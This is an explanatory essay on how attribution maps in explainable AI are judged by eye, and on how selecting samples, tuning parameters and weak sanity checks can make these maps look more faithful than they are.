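# Judging attribution maps by eye: how selecting samples and tuning parameters can inflate interpretability results

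## Attribution maps and the practice of judging them by eye

An attribution map, also called a saliency map, is a heatmap that scores each part of an input, such as a pixel or patch in an image or a word in a text, by its contribution to a model's output. If an image classifier labels a photograph "cat", the map might colour the ears red and the sofa blue, and a reader would conclude that the ears drove the label. Researchers have also used these maps on brain scans, video and speech. The maps belong to explainable AI, the field that tries to make the behaviour of machine-learning models understandable to people.

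Getting a map out of a model takes a procedure, the attribution method, and someone has to run it with particular settings. Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, a study of how much those settings matter, wrote the whole thing as a function:

*a* = *A*(*f*, *x*, *H*)

Here *f* is the model, *x* the input, *H* the set of parameters, *A* the method and *a* the resulting map. For a *d*-by-*d* pixel image, *a* is a grid of the same size with values between −1 and 1, positive where a pixel counts towards the label and negative where it counts against it. A researcher who wants a better-looking *a* can change *x* or *H* without changing the model or the method.

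### How a method produces a map

The simplest methods use the gradient, which measures how much the network's score for one label would change if each pixel's value rose slightly. Pixels with a large effect get a large attribution. Raw gradient maps tend to look like static, so later methods smooth them. SmoothGrad averages the maps from many noisy copies of the image. *Saliency Maps*, a textbook chapter, reports that its inventors suggested about 50 copies, with noise at 10 to 20 per cent of the pixel range. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a path from a blank image to the real one.

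Grad-CAM, the most common method in medical imaging, stops short of the pixels. Late in an image network there is a stack of small grids, called feature maps, each of which responds to some pattern that the network has learned. Grad-CAM computes the gradient of the label's score with respect to every cell of a grid and averages it over the grid, which yields one weight per grid. It then adds up the grids using those weights and sets negative totals to zero:

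*L* = max(0, Σₖ αₖ*A*ᵏ)

where *A*ᵏ is the *k*-th grid and αₖ its weight. Software stretches the result to the size of the image and lays it on top. The familiar soft blobs come from that stretching, since the grids are much coarser than the picture.

Occlusion needs no access to the model's internals. The researcher slides a blank square across the image and records how far the model's score falls at each position. LIME, a related method, repeatedly hides random sets of regions and assigns each region the average score of the versions in which it stayed visible.

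Meaningful Perturbation, the best-known learned-mask method, searches for the smallest region it can blur to bring the score down to nearly zero. It starts from a random guess and improves it in small steps, 300 by default. Keeping the mask small conflicts with lowering the score, because blurring more of the image always makes the score easier to lower. Methods of this kind therefore need a weighting parameter, often written lambda, to balance the two aims. As lambda rises, the mask shrinks from being spread over the picture to a spot.

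### Why there is no correct map to compare with

Anyone can check a label such as "cat" by looking at the photograph, but checking an attribution map would require a full account of which pixels the model used, and that account would make the map unnecessary.

In an example from *Saliency Maps*, a standard network correctly labelled a photograph of ramen "soup bowl" with a probability of 50 per cent. SmoothGrad highlighted the eggs, the meat and the area around the chopsticks. Grad-CAM highlighted the egg and, for unclear reasons, the upper part of the bowl. The network may have relied on the eggs and chopsticks, or on the shape of the bowl and some ingredients. Both explanations are reasonable, and the maps don't show which is true.

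Researchers can avoid this problem by building artificial images in which only one feature predicts the label, but *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), a benchmark of attribution methods, notes that an answer independent of human judgement is rarely available outside such synthetic settings. Asking people to outline the important object does not solve the problem either, because an outline of a dog shows only where the dog is, and the model may have used the lead or the grass.

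So a paper that introduces a method tends to print a row of photographs with their maps for readers to judge. Visual inspection means judging a map, or the method behind it, by looking at examples instead of computing a score. Some influential work relies on it. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, points out that the paper that introduced Integrated Gradients supported the soundness of its maps only with example pictures. Readers find those maps convincing because they highlight the objects a person would look at, a reaction the textbook calls "a severe case of confirmation bias". *Saliency Maps* describes the field's standard of proof more bluntly as "These explanations look about right, let's publish the paper already".

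In the weakest form of this practice, researchers inspect the maps from their own method and declare it a success. Pan and colleagues, for instance, described the attributions from their 2021 method as "obviously better" than the alternatives. It is hard to say what map would have counted against that claim, and the people judging the maps had the most reason to like them.

### Scores that can replace the eye

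Attribution maps can also be judged numerically. Insertion and deletion scores measure faithfulness, which is how well a map reflects what the model actually used. For the deletion score, a program removes parts of the input in order of attribution, highest first, and tracks the model's output. If the map is faithful, the output should collapse early, so a low score is good. For the insertion score, the program adds the parts to a blank image in the same order, and a high score is good. Each score is the area under the curve of the model's output, which equals the curve's average height.

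Suppose a classifier labels an image "dog" with probability 0.90, and the image is divided into four patches. One map gives patches A, B, C and D the attributions 0.8, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. Another map ranks them in the opposite order. The invented numbers below are the model's output after each step.

| Map and test | Start | 1 patch | 2 patches | 3 patches | 4 patches | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
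| A first, deletion | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.29 |
| A first, insertion | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| D first, deletion | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.65 |
| D first, insertion | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.29 |

The map that starts with A scores better on both tests, but real comparisons are closer. *ConEx* (2026), which introduces a method of the same name, compares nine methods on photographs of birds. On one network, Grad-CAM scored 55.7 for insertion and 12.6 for deletion (on a scale of 0 to 100), while ConEx scored 59.5 and 8.2. All nine methods scored between 46.9 and 59.5 for insertion on that network.

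A localisation score instead measures whether the map falls in a region known in advance, such as a box that an annotator drew around the object. One version takes the share of the attribution inside the box; another, the Pointing Game, checks only whether the map's peak lands there. If the dog fills patches A and C, while B holds its lead, the first map puts 1.0 of its total 1.6 inside the box, a share of 0.63, and its peak is a hit. The attribution on the lead lowers the map's share even though the lead did raise the model's output, so localisation is at best a stand-in for faithfulness. Pesapane, Rotili and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Mammography*, reviewed a benchmark that used boxes drawn by radiologists. Although the classifier itself performed acceptably, the peak of a Grad-CAM map hit the lesion only 41 per cent of the time, and two variants of the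 method scored 30 and 35 per cent.

### What visual inspection lets in

*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020), a position paper from Facebook's AI laboratory, makes the fullest case against judging attribution maps by eye. Leavitt and Morcos argue that an evocative graphic gives people a strong feeling of understanding whether or not it depicts the model accurately, so they stop checking sooner than they should. In their view, this leaves two assumptions unchecked: that the method represents something real about the model, and that the examples shown are typical of the behaviour they illustrate. They could already cite evidence against the first assumption from tests in which several methods produced nearly the same map after researchers had scrambled the model.

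Inspecting maps by eye puts the second assumption at risk. Leavitt and Morcos argued that looking at pictures cannot cover the number of models, samples and parameter settings that a robust test would need. For example, Bansal and colleagues studied seven methods on 1,735 images, which would come to 12,145 maps even with one map per image and method and every parameter at a single value. Nobody prints or studies that many, so someone has to select a subset.

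Selecting which maps to show allows cherry-picking, which here means choosing what to report by how good the result looks. Leavitt and Morcos noted that this can be intentional or unintentional. A researcher who drops a muddled map because it "doesn't illustrate the point well" has cherry-picked, even without meaning to mislead anyone. Leavitt and Morcos also compared inspection to a Rorschach test, in which people find their own preoccupations in inkblots. When a map shows a few warm patches near an object, viewers can easily supply a reason why those patches matter, because they usually have a theory already.

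Their last criticism is that visual inspection adds researcher degrees of freedom. Simmons and colleagues popularised the term in 2011 for the many defensible choices a researcher can make after seeing how they affect the result, such as whether to collect more data or which observations to exclude. With attribution maps, the choices include which images to show and which parameter values to use, and the researcher sees the result as soon as the map appears.

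Leavitt and Morcos argued that cherry-picking could change a paper's conclusions, but they did not count the papers where it had. Such a count would be difficult because the discarded maps are not published. They still wanted researchers to look at maps and use intuition to form hypotheses, provided that each hypothesis was then put to a test it could fail.

### How common evaluation by example is

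The standard historical figure for how often papers support explanation methods with examples alone comes from Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*. They reviewed 312 papers that introduced an explanation method of any kind at twelve computer-science conferences between 2014 and 2020. A third offered only what they call anecdotal evidence, meaning individual, potentially cherry-picked examples that look reasonable. About 58 per cent applied a quantitative evaluation, and 22 per cent ran a study with users. The share of papers relying only on examples fell over the period.

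For the newest large count, *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences, mostly from 2023 and 2024. Authors claimed to test faithfulness in 56 per cent of the papers and to run a user study in 11 per cent. None of the questions was about relying on examples alone. The 44 per cent with no claimed faithfulness test is a rough ceiling for that practice, since those papers may still measure something else. The figure is also rough because the language model recorded only what authors claimed, and agreed with human readers on 88 per cent of a sample of 25 answers.

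Counts closer to Nauta's come from medical imaging, where three reviews from 2026 recorded how researchers judged their explanations. One is the mammography review by Pesapane and colleagues. The others are *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging* (Al-Hammad, Khatatbeh and colleagues, 2026) and *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for 3D Medical Imaging* (Bhati, Nahata and colleagues, 2026).

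| Review | Studies | Published | Share relying on inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nauta and colleagues | 312, all fields | 2014–2020 | 33%, examples only |
| Pesapane and colleagues | 14, mammography | 2015–2026 | 36%, visual plausibility only |
| Al-Hammad and colleagues | 61, dental imaging | 2022–2026 | 44%, qualitative assessment |
| Bhati and colleagues | 32, 3D scans | 2018–2026 | 88%, no numerical score for the map |

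The last row has the loosest category, because it includes expert comparison and studies that did not evaluate their maps at all. The samples are small and the categories differ, so the table cannot show a trend, but it does show that judging maps by eye continued after the period Nauta and colleagues studied, at least among people who apply the methods. Of the 61 dental studies, 56 included some check that the highlighted area was anatomically plausible, and none tested faithfulness.

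These figures probably understate how much evaluation relies on visual inspection. According to *xAI-CV* (2025), a survey of explainable AI for computer vision, researchers often use direct observation alongside metrics, so a paper can report a deletion score and still rely on its pictures to persuade readers. Researchers also usually judge their own maps. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) found that only 0.7 per cent of papers over a decade tested explanations on people. That is far below the other counts of user studies, perhaps because it covers the whole literature and not only the selective conferences.

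Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. Five had not evaluated whether their explanations were correct, but thought they would be because the explanations matched their expectations. Nine said it was unclear how to choose a method's parameters. Without a correct answer to compare a map with, someone unsure how to set a parameter can easily end up choosing whichever value gives the nicest picture.

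Judging maps by eye leads to two habits, each affecting a different term of *A*(*f*, *x*, *H*). The first is to draw inputs *x* at random, compute their maps, and keep only the samples whose maps look sharp and sensible to the person selecting them. The second is to adjust a weighting parameter in *H* for each experiment until the map looks best, then present that map as the method's output.

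## Why a convincing map need not reflect the model

Picking the best-looking maps, or the parameter value that produces them, can mislead because the best-looking maps may not be the most faithful. Faithfulness depends on the model, and a viewer sees only the image and the map.

### What viewers look for

In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) asked 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision to compare maps of the same image and explain their preferences. The students disliked maps that were "too noisy", praised one that "better matches the object", and faulted some sharp maps because they "miss structure around the object". In other words, they wanted clean edges, compact regions and good overlap with the object they would have pointed to themselves.

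A convincing map does not show that the model used the highlighted region. A method can copy edges from the photograph into the map regardless of what the model has learned. Compactness often comes from the method too. For instance, raising lambda in Meaningful Perturbation shrinks the mask.

A map that overlaps the object is harder to dismiss, since a network that recognises dogs presumably uses the dog. Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, tested this with a network that could not use part of the picture. They trained a version of VGG16, a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs, with every connection from the bottom 9 of the 14 rows in its last feature maps fixed at zero. This cut off the lowest 54 rows of pixels, or 24 per cent of the image. The network's top five guesses still included the right label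 87 per cent of the time.

They then gave it images made of two pictures of the same class, one in the part that could affect the output and one in the part that could not. Grad-CAM and most related methods highlighted areas in both. Grad-CAM does this because it gives each feature map a single weight αₖ for its whole area. If a feature map responds to fur, and fur at the top of the image raises the score for "dog", fur at the bottom gets a positive attribution as well. A viewer who saw both dogs highlighted would have no reason to suspect that one of them was irrelevant.

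### Randomising the weights and the labels

Few researchers build a network with a known blind spot. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests that work on ordinary networks, which Leavitt and Morcos cited. Both tests change something that should affect an explanation and check whether the map changes too.

In the weight test, the researchers took a trained network and its maps, replaced the weights in the layer nearest the output with random numbers, and recomputed the maps. They then randomised the next layer down as well, and continued until no learned weights were left. This took 17 steps for Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier. At each step they compared the new maps with the originals by eye and with several similarity measures.

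For the label test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a handwritten 3 might be labelled 7, and trained new networks on them. A network trained this way can only memorise the labels, and those in the experiment scored above 95 per cent on their training images but no better than guessing on new ones. The researchers then compared these networks' maps with those from a network trained on the true labels.

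| Method | Random weights | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Map changes | Map changes substantially |
| Grad-CAM | Map changes | Map changes and becomes more disconnected |
| Guided backpropagation | Almost no change | Some change, but most of the digit stays positive |
| Integrated Gradients; gradient times input | Signs change, but the object stays visible | Signs change, but the object stays visible |

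Guided backpropagation is a variant of the gradient method that discards negative values on the way back through the network. Its maps look cleaner than plain gradient maps, and in these tests they barely depended on what the network had learned.

Integrated Gradients maps of a junco, a small bird, still looked like explanations after they had lost most of their information about the model. The bird was recognisable even after the researchers had randomised several blocks of the network. Yet the rank correlation between the old and new maps, counting positive and negative attributions separately, fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers.

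An Integrated Gradients map can resemble the input even when the model's weights are random, because the method multiplies the averaged gradient by the input (strictly, by the input's difference from a blank image). Suppose the input is a handwritten digit, with white strokes stored as 1 and a black background stored as 0. Multiplying it by any set of numbers, learned or random, leaves the background at 0 and produces something shaped like the digit. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, measured this effect by computing Integrated Gradients with and without the multiplication. Without it, the maps looked random once three layers had been randomised. With it, they kept the structure of the image and were about twice as similar to the original maps. The problem did not occur with text. A word's attribution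 is a sum over many numbers, whose positive and negative parts tend to cancel, so both versions changed as soon as one layer was randomised. The researchers recommend comparing maps with and without the multiplication to see how much of the picture comes from the input.

Adebayo and colleagues made the same point with an edge detector, a classical filter that marks abrupt changes in brightness. It uses no model or training, so it cannot explain any model's decision. Its output still looked strikingly like some attribution maps, especially those from guided backpropagation. The researchers warned that viewers who took those edges for an explanation risked confirmation bias.

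They also worked out why edges appear for a network with a single layer of random filters. The gradient at a pixel depends on which of the units around it are active. The pattern of activity is the same across a flat patch of sky, so the gradient is too. The pattern changes at an edge, so the gradient changes and the edge shows up in the map.

However, a map that looks like the output of an edge detector may still reflect the model. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) introduces a method whose maps can look that way, and tests it on 100 ImageNet photographs. The regions selected before and after the model's weights were fully randomised shared only about 4 per cent of their combined area. By contrast, *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) reports that maps from one of its own methods, SplitLRP, scored about 0.99 out of 1 for similarity to the originals after a network's last three layers were randomised.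 These cases could be distinguished only by recomputing the maps after randomisation.

### Objections to the checks

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that the test results reflected a quirk of the tasks rather than a fault in the methods. Each image in MNIST, the set of handwritten digits that Adebayo and colleagues used, contains only a digit, so a trained network should rely on the digit and an untrained network also responds mainly to it. The two networks' maps may match because both are correct. In causal inference terms, the task is a confounder because it affects both what the trained network learns and which images the researchers use to test the method. ImageNet photographs, which often show one centred object, may have the same problem.

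To address this, they designed tasks in which a trained network has to ignore something conspicuous. In one, they put two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the one from a chosen group of classes determined the label. With guided backpropagation, an untrained network's map covered both photographs, while the trained network's map covered only the espresso. In another, they added a rectangle or a circle to a digit and trained one network to name the shape and another to name the digit. Each network's map highlighted the object it had to name. So guided backpropagation does depend on the model, at least when the task requires the network to ignore part of the image.

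Their evidence consists of example maps, though they had the advantage of knowing which object the network needed. They also accepted the principle behind the tests, that nobody should explain a model with a method whose results don't depend on it. Their reply weakens the case for banning guided backpropagation, but it does not make the method's maps of ordinary photographs more informative. If a trained and an untrained network produce much the same map for a photograph of a bird, nobody can infer from that map what the trained network learned, even if the map happens to be right.

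Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) raised a different objection in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* after noticing that two kinds of test disagreed. Guided backpropagation did badly when they randomised the network, but clearly beat plain gradients on a faithfulness test similar to deletion. They found two reasons for the disagreement.

One weakness of the weight randomisation test is that noisy maps score well. The test compares maps made before and after the model's weights are randomised, and the less similar they are, the better the result. A method that drew new random dots each time would therefore get a top score. Plain gradient maps contain a lot of noise, which raises their scores.

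The other reason is that randomising from the top leaves the lower layers intact for most of the test. If those layers do not respond to the smooth surface of a lake, no later layer can use it. A faithful map should then leave the lake blank before and after randomisation, so some similarity between the two maps is correct. Binder and colleagues concluded that researchers should not use the checks to rank methods or as the sole reason to discard one.

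The verdict can also depend on how researchers measure similarity. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) tests a medical-image classifier with built-in maps. It reports that full randomisation left the maps' cosine similarity at 0.963, which looks like a clear failure, but reduced the overlap between the top tenth of patches to 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. Smooth maps with no negative values nearly always have a high cosine similarity, even when their highest scores fall on different patches. For example, maps with patch scores of 5, 6, 5 and 6, 5, 6 have a cosine similarity of 0.99.

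These objections narrow the use of the checks. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, calls passing them necessary but not sufficient. Given the points about tasks and lower layers, passing is necessary only where a faithful map should have changed. It is not sufficient because Grad-CAM passed both tests in 2018 and still highlighted the part of the image that Taimeskhanov and colleagues had disconnected.

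### What people learn from looking

An early experiment, from 2018, gave discouraging evidence about whether people can learn something useful from the maps, regardless of how the maps perform in other tests. TCAV's developers, whose method measures a model's reliance on concepts such as "striped" instead of on pixels, trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a word printed in each picture. In some training sets the word always matched the picture, and in others it was unreliable. They then tested the networks on pictures without words to find out whether they relied on the picture or the caption.

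Fifty online workers then looked at maps from Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad and rated how important the picture and the caption were to the model. They identified the more important one 52 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing. They were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right. For cabs, one network relied far more on the picture, but the workers judged the caption more important. The experiment covered only two methods and three classes, and captions are full of sharp edges, which may have made this a particularly hard case.

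In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) compared people's opinions of saliency maps with their task performance and with computed scores. The 166 participants, all graduates in information or communication technology, each saw maps from only one method (Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation or LIME). They estimated how accurate a classifier was on a class of images and predicted which further images it would label correctly.

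Participants reported about the same satisfaction and trust with all three methods, but they estimated accuracy best with Grad-CAM. Their estimates were off by an average of 18.1 percentage points, compared with 20.3 for guided backpropagation and 21.3 for LIME. Even the Grad-CAM group made the wrong prediction for 37 per cent of images. Guided backpropagation, however, did best on four of the seven computed scores, including deletion and localisation, though it did worst on insertion. Such scores also have weaknesses, so the study cannot establish which method was most faithful. It does show that people's satisfaction with a map is a poor measure of how much the map helps them.

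Bhusal and colleagues used the same method, plain gradient maps, on three versions of each classifier: one with ordinary training, one trained on images altered to mislead it (adversarial training), and one that combined adversarial training with a smoothing step inside the network. The students rated each map from 1 to 5 on whether it gave enough information to understand the decision and whether it made them trust the classification. The images came from Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs). The faithfulness score in the table is based on removing pixels, and higher is better. Where a cell has two values, the first is for Fashion-MNIST.

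| Training | Sufficiency | Trust | Faithfulness | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.08 | 2.02 | 0.22; 0.20 | 89.9; 90.9 |
| Adversarial | 2.99 | 3.08 | 0.21; 0.23 | 79.9; 80.5 |
| Adversarial with smoothing | 3.33 | 3.14 | 0.23; 0.24 | 80.3; 80.8 |

Trust rose by more than a point while faithfulness hardly changed, and the networks misclassified ordinary images about twice as often. The cleaner maps may well accurately show networks that respond to fewer pixels, and those networks resisted misleading images far better. But the students were rating how much they trusted the model's classifications, and they gave higher ratings to the less accurate models.

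### Conspicuous features and useful ones

A well-known success for attribution maps came in 2019, when Lapuschkin and colleagues applied layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) to a classifier that told horses from cars. LRP distributes a network's output backward through its layers, and the resulting map highlighted a photographer's watermark. The watermark was more common in one class than the other, so the map seemed to show that the network was using it as a shortcut.

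Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) asked in *Feature salience* whether the map would have highlighted the watermark anyway. They took 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs and made three training sets. In the confounded set, 80 per cent of the dog photographs and 20 per cent of the cat photographs had a translucent watermark over part of the image, so the watermark helped to predict the label. In the balanced set, half of each class had it, which made it useless for prediction. The third set had no watermarks. The researchers trained 25 networks on each set, using five random splits of the data and five random starting points.

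The networks did learn different things. Clark and colleagues measured performance by the chance that a network ranks a random image of one class above a random image of the other, where 0.5 is guessing. Networks trained on the confounded set scored 0.92 on similar images but only 0.79 when the watermark was no longer informative. Networks trained on the balanced set scored about 0.89 on both. If the maps reflected what the networks had learned, those for the confounded networks should have put much more attribution on the watermark than those for the balanced networks.

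Clark and colleagues tested five methods, including Integrated Gradients and two versions of LRP. For each map, they divided the average attribution in the watermark's area by the average over the whole image. The ratio was around 2 when the test image had a watermark and around 1 when it did not, whichever set the network had trained on. Across all the networks, the presence of a watermark accounted for 45 to 67 per cent of the variation in the ratio, depending on the method, while the training set (confounded or balanced) accounted for 2 to 3 per cent. A simple edge filter, which uses no network, produced a similar increase when a watermark was present.

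They then reversed how colours were stored, so that dark pixels had high values and bright ones low values. This leaves the picture unchanged, and the retrained networks performed about as well as before. But with Gradient SHAP and one version of LRP, the watermark now lowered the attribution in its area, and the same happened with Integrated Gradients for two of the three training sets. This fits the earlier finding about multiplying by the input, since a bright watermark gets a large attribution when bright pixels have high values. The other two methods still highlighted the watermark, apparently because of its edges.

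A second experiment, on 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles, changed the brightness of whole images instead of adding a watermark. All but one of the methods again assigned more attribution to lightness in brighter test images, whether or not brightness had predicted the label in training.

The study supports a strong conclusion about these five methods, but it may not extend to all attribution maps, because Clark and colleagues did not test Grad-CAM and discarded the signs of the attributions, where Adebayo and colleagues had found most of the change. A network may also use a feature that gives no clue to the class. For example, a network trained on the balanced set might use the watermark to subtract it from the fur underneath, and a faithful map would then highlight it. The maps assigned the most attribution to the watermark for networks that had never encountered one, which may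 partly reflect a real effect on those networks' output. Even so, a viewer who saw the watermark highlighted could not have told whether the network relied on it as a clue. The 2019 map was right about the horses, but it would probably have looked much the same if the network had not relied on the watermark in that way.

### The untrained network as a control

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and ran a standard analysis. The results appeared to show brain activity related to the people's emotions. The analysis tested many points in the brain without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

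*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, a position paper from December 2025, argues that research on AI models has the same problem. It defines a dead salmon as an analysis that returns an explanation for a system known not to contain what the explanation describes. The paper collects cases from across the field, including attribution maps of randomised networks. An untrained network is a good source of such cases because its layers still filter the image and respond to edges and textures, which gives a method plenty of structure to display.

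The paper's proposal is to treat an explanation as a statistical finding and test it against an explicit alternative. The researcher chooses a number that measures how well the explanation fits the model. For an attribution map, this could be the correlation between the attributions and what happens to the output when someone actually changes those parts of the input. The researcher then resets the network to random weights *B* times, produces an explanation for each random network in the same way, and measures how well each one fits. The p-value, roughly the probability of a fit this good if training had contributed nothing, is

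*p* = (1 + *n*) / (*B* + 1)

where *n* is the number of random networks whose explanations fit at least as well. With 20 random networks and none that match the trained one, *p* is 1/21, or 0.048. If a single random network matches it, *p* rises to 2/21, or 0.095. The test needs no extra training, so 20 repetitions are cheap for most methods.

The 2018 weight test checks whether the maps of trained and random networks look different, which noise passes easily. The newer test addresses this objection by checking whether the map fits the trained network better than the other maps fit theirs. Noise would not pass, because it would fit none of the networks.

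The paper's demonstrations use probes instead of attribution maps. A probe is a small classifier trained to detect a piece of information in a network's internal activity. On film reviews, probes could tell positive from negative far better than chance at every layer of BERT, a language model. However, no layer gave clearly better results than probes on 100 random versions of BERT. When the task was to identify parts of speech, such as noun or verb, only the middle layers did clearly better than the random versions. It is an open question how much published evidence from attribution maps would hold up under the same comparison.

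*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* itself calls beating a random network a low bar. Several incompatible explanations can fit a trained network equally well, and all of them would pass this test. Comparisons with other networks can be more specific. Resetting one block of layers tests whether an explanation depends on what that block learned, and comparing with a partly trained network can show whether it depends on the later stages of training.

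## Sampling at random and keeping only the clear examples

Suppose a researcher draws 50 photographs at random and computes an attribution map for each. Ten of the maps look sharp and sensible to the researcher, who considers them clear examples. The other 40 are muddled. The researcher prints six of the ten with the caption "randomly sampled images".

The caption is true of the 50 photographs but not of the six in the figure, because a photograph with a muddled map could not appear there. A random sample would have shown readers how good the method's maps usually are, which they can't tell from six clear ones.

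### What a trusting reader would infer

A reader who believes the caption can work out how common clear maps must be. If a share *p* of all maps is clear, six random maps will all be clear with probability *p*⁶. For a low *p* this is so unlikely that the reader can rule it out. The usual 95 per cent standard rules out every *p* that gives a probability below 0.05, so the lowest share left is

*p* = 0.05^(1/6) = 0.61

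The reader concludes with 95 per cent confidence that at least 61 per cent of the method's maps are clear, but the researcher found only 10 clear maps out of 50, or 20 per cent. That result is consistent with a true share of roughly 11 to 33 per cent, so bad luck in drawing the 50 photographs cannot explain the difference. If the researcher had picked six of the 50 maps at random, the chance that all six would be clear would have been about 1 in 76,000.

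The reader's calculation is correct, but it assumes that muddled maps could have been printed too. If the researcher prints only clear maps, the result depends only on how many are printed. The researcher can print more clear maps by computing more maps, as the table shows for two true shares of clear maps.

| Clear maps shown | Share the reader infers | Average draws needed if 20% are clear | Average draws needed if 5% are clear |
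|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | at least 37% | 15 | 60 |
| 6 | at least 61% | 30 | 120 |
| 10 | at least 74% | 50 | 200 |
| 20 | at least 86% | 100 | 400 |

A larger figure misleads the reader more here, although it would normally give better evidence. The extra maps also take little time to compute. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (*Grad-ECLIP*, 2025) timed Grad-CAM at about 0.011 seconds per image on one graphics card, so the 400 maps in the last row would take less than five seconds.

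The same reasoning applies to any measure of quality. If *r* is the share of maps that are clear, then

average quality = *r* × (average for clear maps) + (1 − *r*) × (average for muddled maps)

If clear maps have an average localisation score of 0.8, muddled ones average 0.3, and the share of clear maps, *r*, is 0.2, then the method's average is 0.40, but the maps in a figure showing only clear examples average 0.8. The inflation equals (1 − *r*) times the gap between the two groups' averages. It disappears if muddled maps score as well as clear ones. This could happen when the score measures faithfulness, because a map can look convincing without reflecting the model. Even then, the figure exaggerates how often the method produces a readable map.

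Selection can also make one of two equally good methods look better than the other. Suppose methods A and B each produce a clear map for 20 per cent of photographs, independently of each other. Among 50 photographs, about eight will have a clear map from A and a muddled one from B, and about eight will have the reverse. The inventor of either method could make a persuasive comparison by showing only the eight or so photographs that favour it.

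Real attribution methods can come fairly close to succeeding independently of each other. *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2022) scored maps by how well they located the right part of an image. The scores of Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients had a rank correlation of only 0.34 on VGG11, a smaller relative of VGG16, and 0.18 on ResNet-18, where 1 would mean the methods ranked the images identically. Someone who chose images because Grad-CAM did well on them would therefore often choose images on which Integrated Gradients did not do well.

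### Filters that narrow a claim and filters that bias it

Researchers often have good reasons to leave images out. Rao and colleagues used only photographs that the network had classified with a confidence of at least 0.99. They planned to join several photographs into one picture and wanted each to contain strong evidence for its own class and little for the others. They set this rule before they had any maps, so it couldn't favour photographs whose maps looked good.

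This kind of filter limits the results to maps of confidently classified photographs, which readers can take into account if they know the rule. Many papers similarly restrict their examples to images that the model classified correctly, which makes sense if the aim is to find out what a successful decision relied on.

The narrowing can still be severe. In *Evaluating classification and explainability in multimodal petrographic image analysis*, Wood, Karakuş and Eyüpoğlu (2026) studied a network that identifies mineral grains in thin slices of rock. It correctly labelled 62 per cent of 105,802 grains, but only 16 per cent of the grains of sanidine, a type of feldspar. A figure limited to correctly labelled sanidine would leave out about five-sixths of the sanidine grains, including every error someone might want explained.

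Filtering on the maps themselves is different because the maps are what is being evaluated. If a researcher drops maps that are "too noisy" or "hard to interpret", the claim that the method gives readable maps becomes circular, even if the researcher describes the remaining images honestly, because those images were chosen for having readable maps.

A rule about the model can still end up selecting samples by how their maps look. If a researcher sees muddled maps at a confidence threshold of 0.90 and raises the threshold until the figure improves at 0.99, the maps have influenced the choice of sample. The published rule would mention only confidence and would look exactly like that of Rao and colleagues. Readers therefore need to know what the rule was and whether the researcher set it before or after seeing the maps.

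### How much difference hand-picking makes

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) compared hand-picked and random examples of feature visualisations, not attribution maps. A feature visualisation is a synthetic image that a program adjusts until it strongly activates one of a network's feature maps. The best-known examples are striking, and critics had asked whether they were typical.

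Borowski and colleagues showed ten participants reference images for a feature map and asked which of two new photographs would also activate it strongly. The references were either feature visualisations or ordinary photographs chosen for their effect on the same feature map. The researchers tested 45 feature maps, 36 sampled at random and nine hand-picked because they were easy to interpret. Most of the nine came from an overview by the developers of the visualisation method.

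Participants were right 82 per cent of the time with feature visualisations and 92 per cent with photographs. They did slightly better on the hand-picked feature maps, but the difference was not statistically significant for feature visualisations (*p* = 0.18) or photographs (*p* = 0.59). It was significant when the researchers pooled the two types of image (*p* = 0.035). They concluded that hand-picking had a small effect, if any, and that unrepresentative examples were a minor concern.

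That conclusion is stronger than the data support. With ten people and nine hand-picked feature maps, a moderate effect could easily fail to reach significance, and there was little room for improvement over 92 per cent. The hand-picked feature maps also all came from one of the four branches in each of the network's modules, while the random ones came from all four, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of selection from that of location.

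The experiment also measured how much the images helped participants make a prediction, whereas an author choosing a figure selects for appearance. Borowski and colleagues asked about appearance separately. Before the main task, participants rated how intuitive they found the visualisations of three hand-picked feature maps, on a scale from −100 to 100. The ratings varied widely and averaged close to neutral, so an example that one researcher picks for its clarity may not seem clear to other people.

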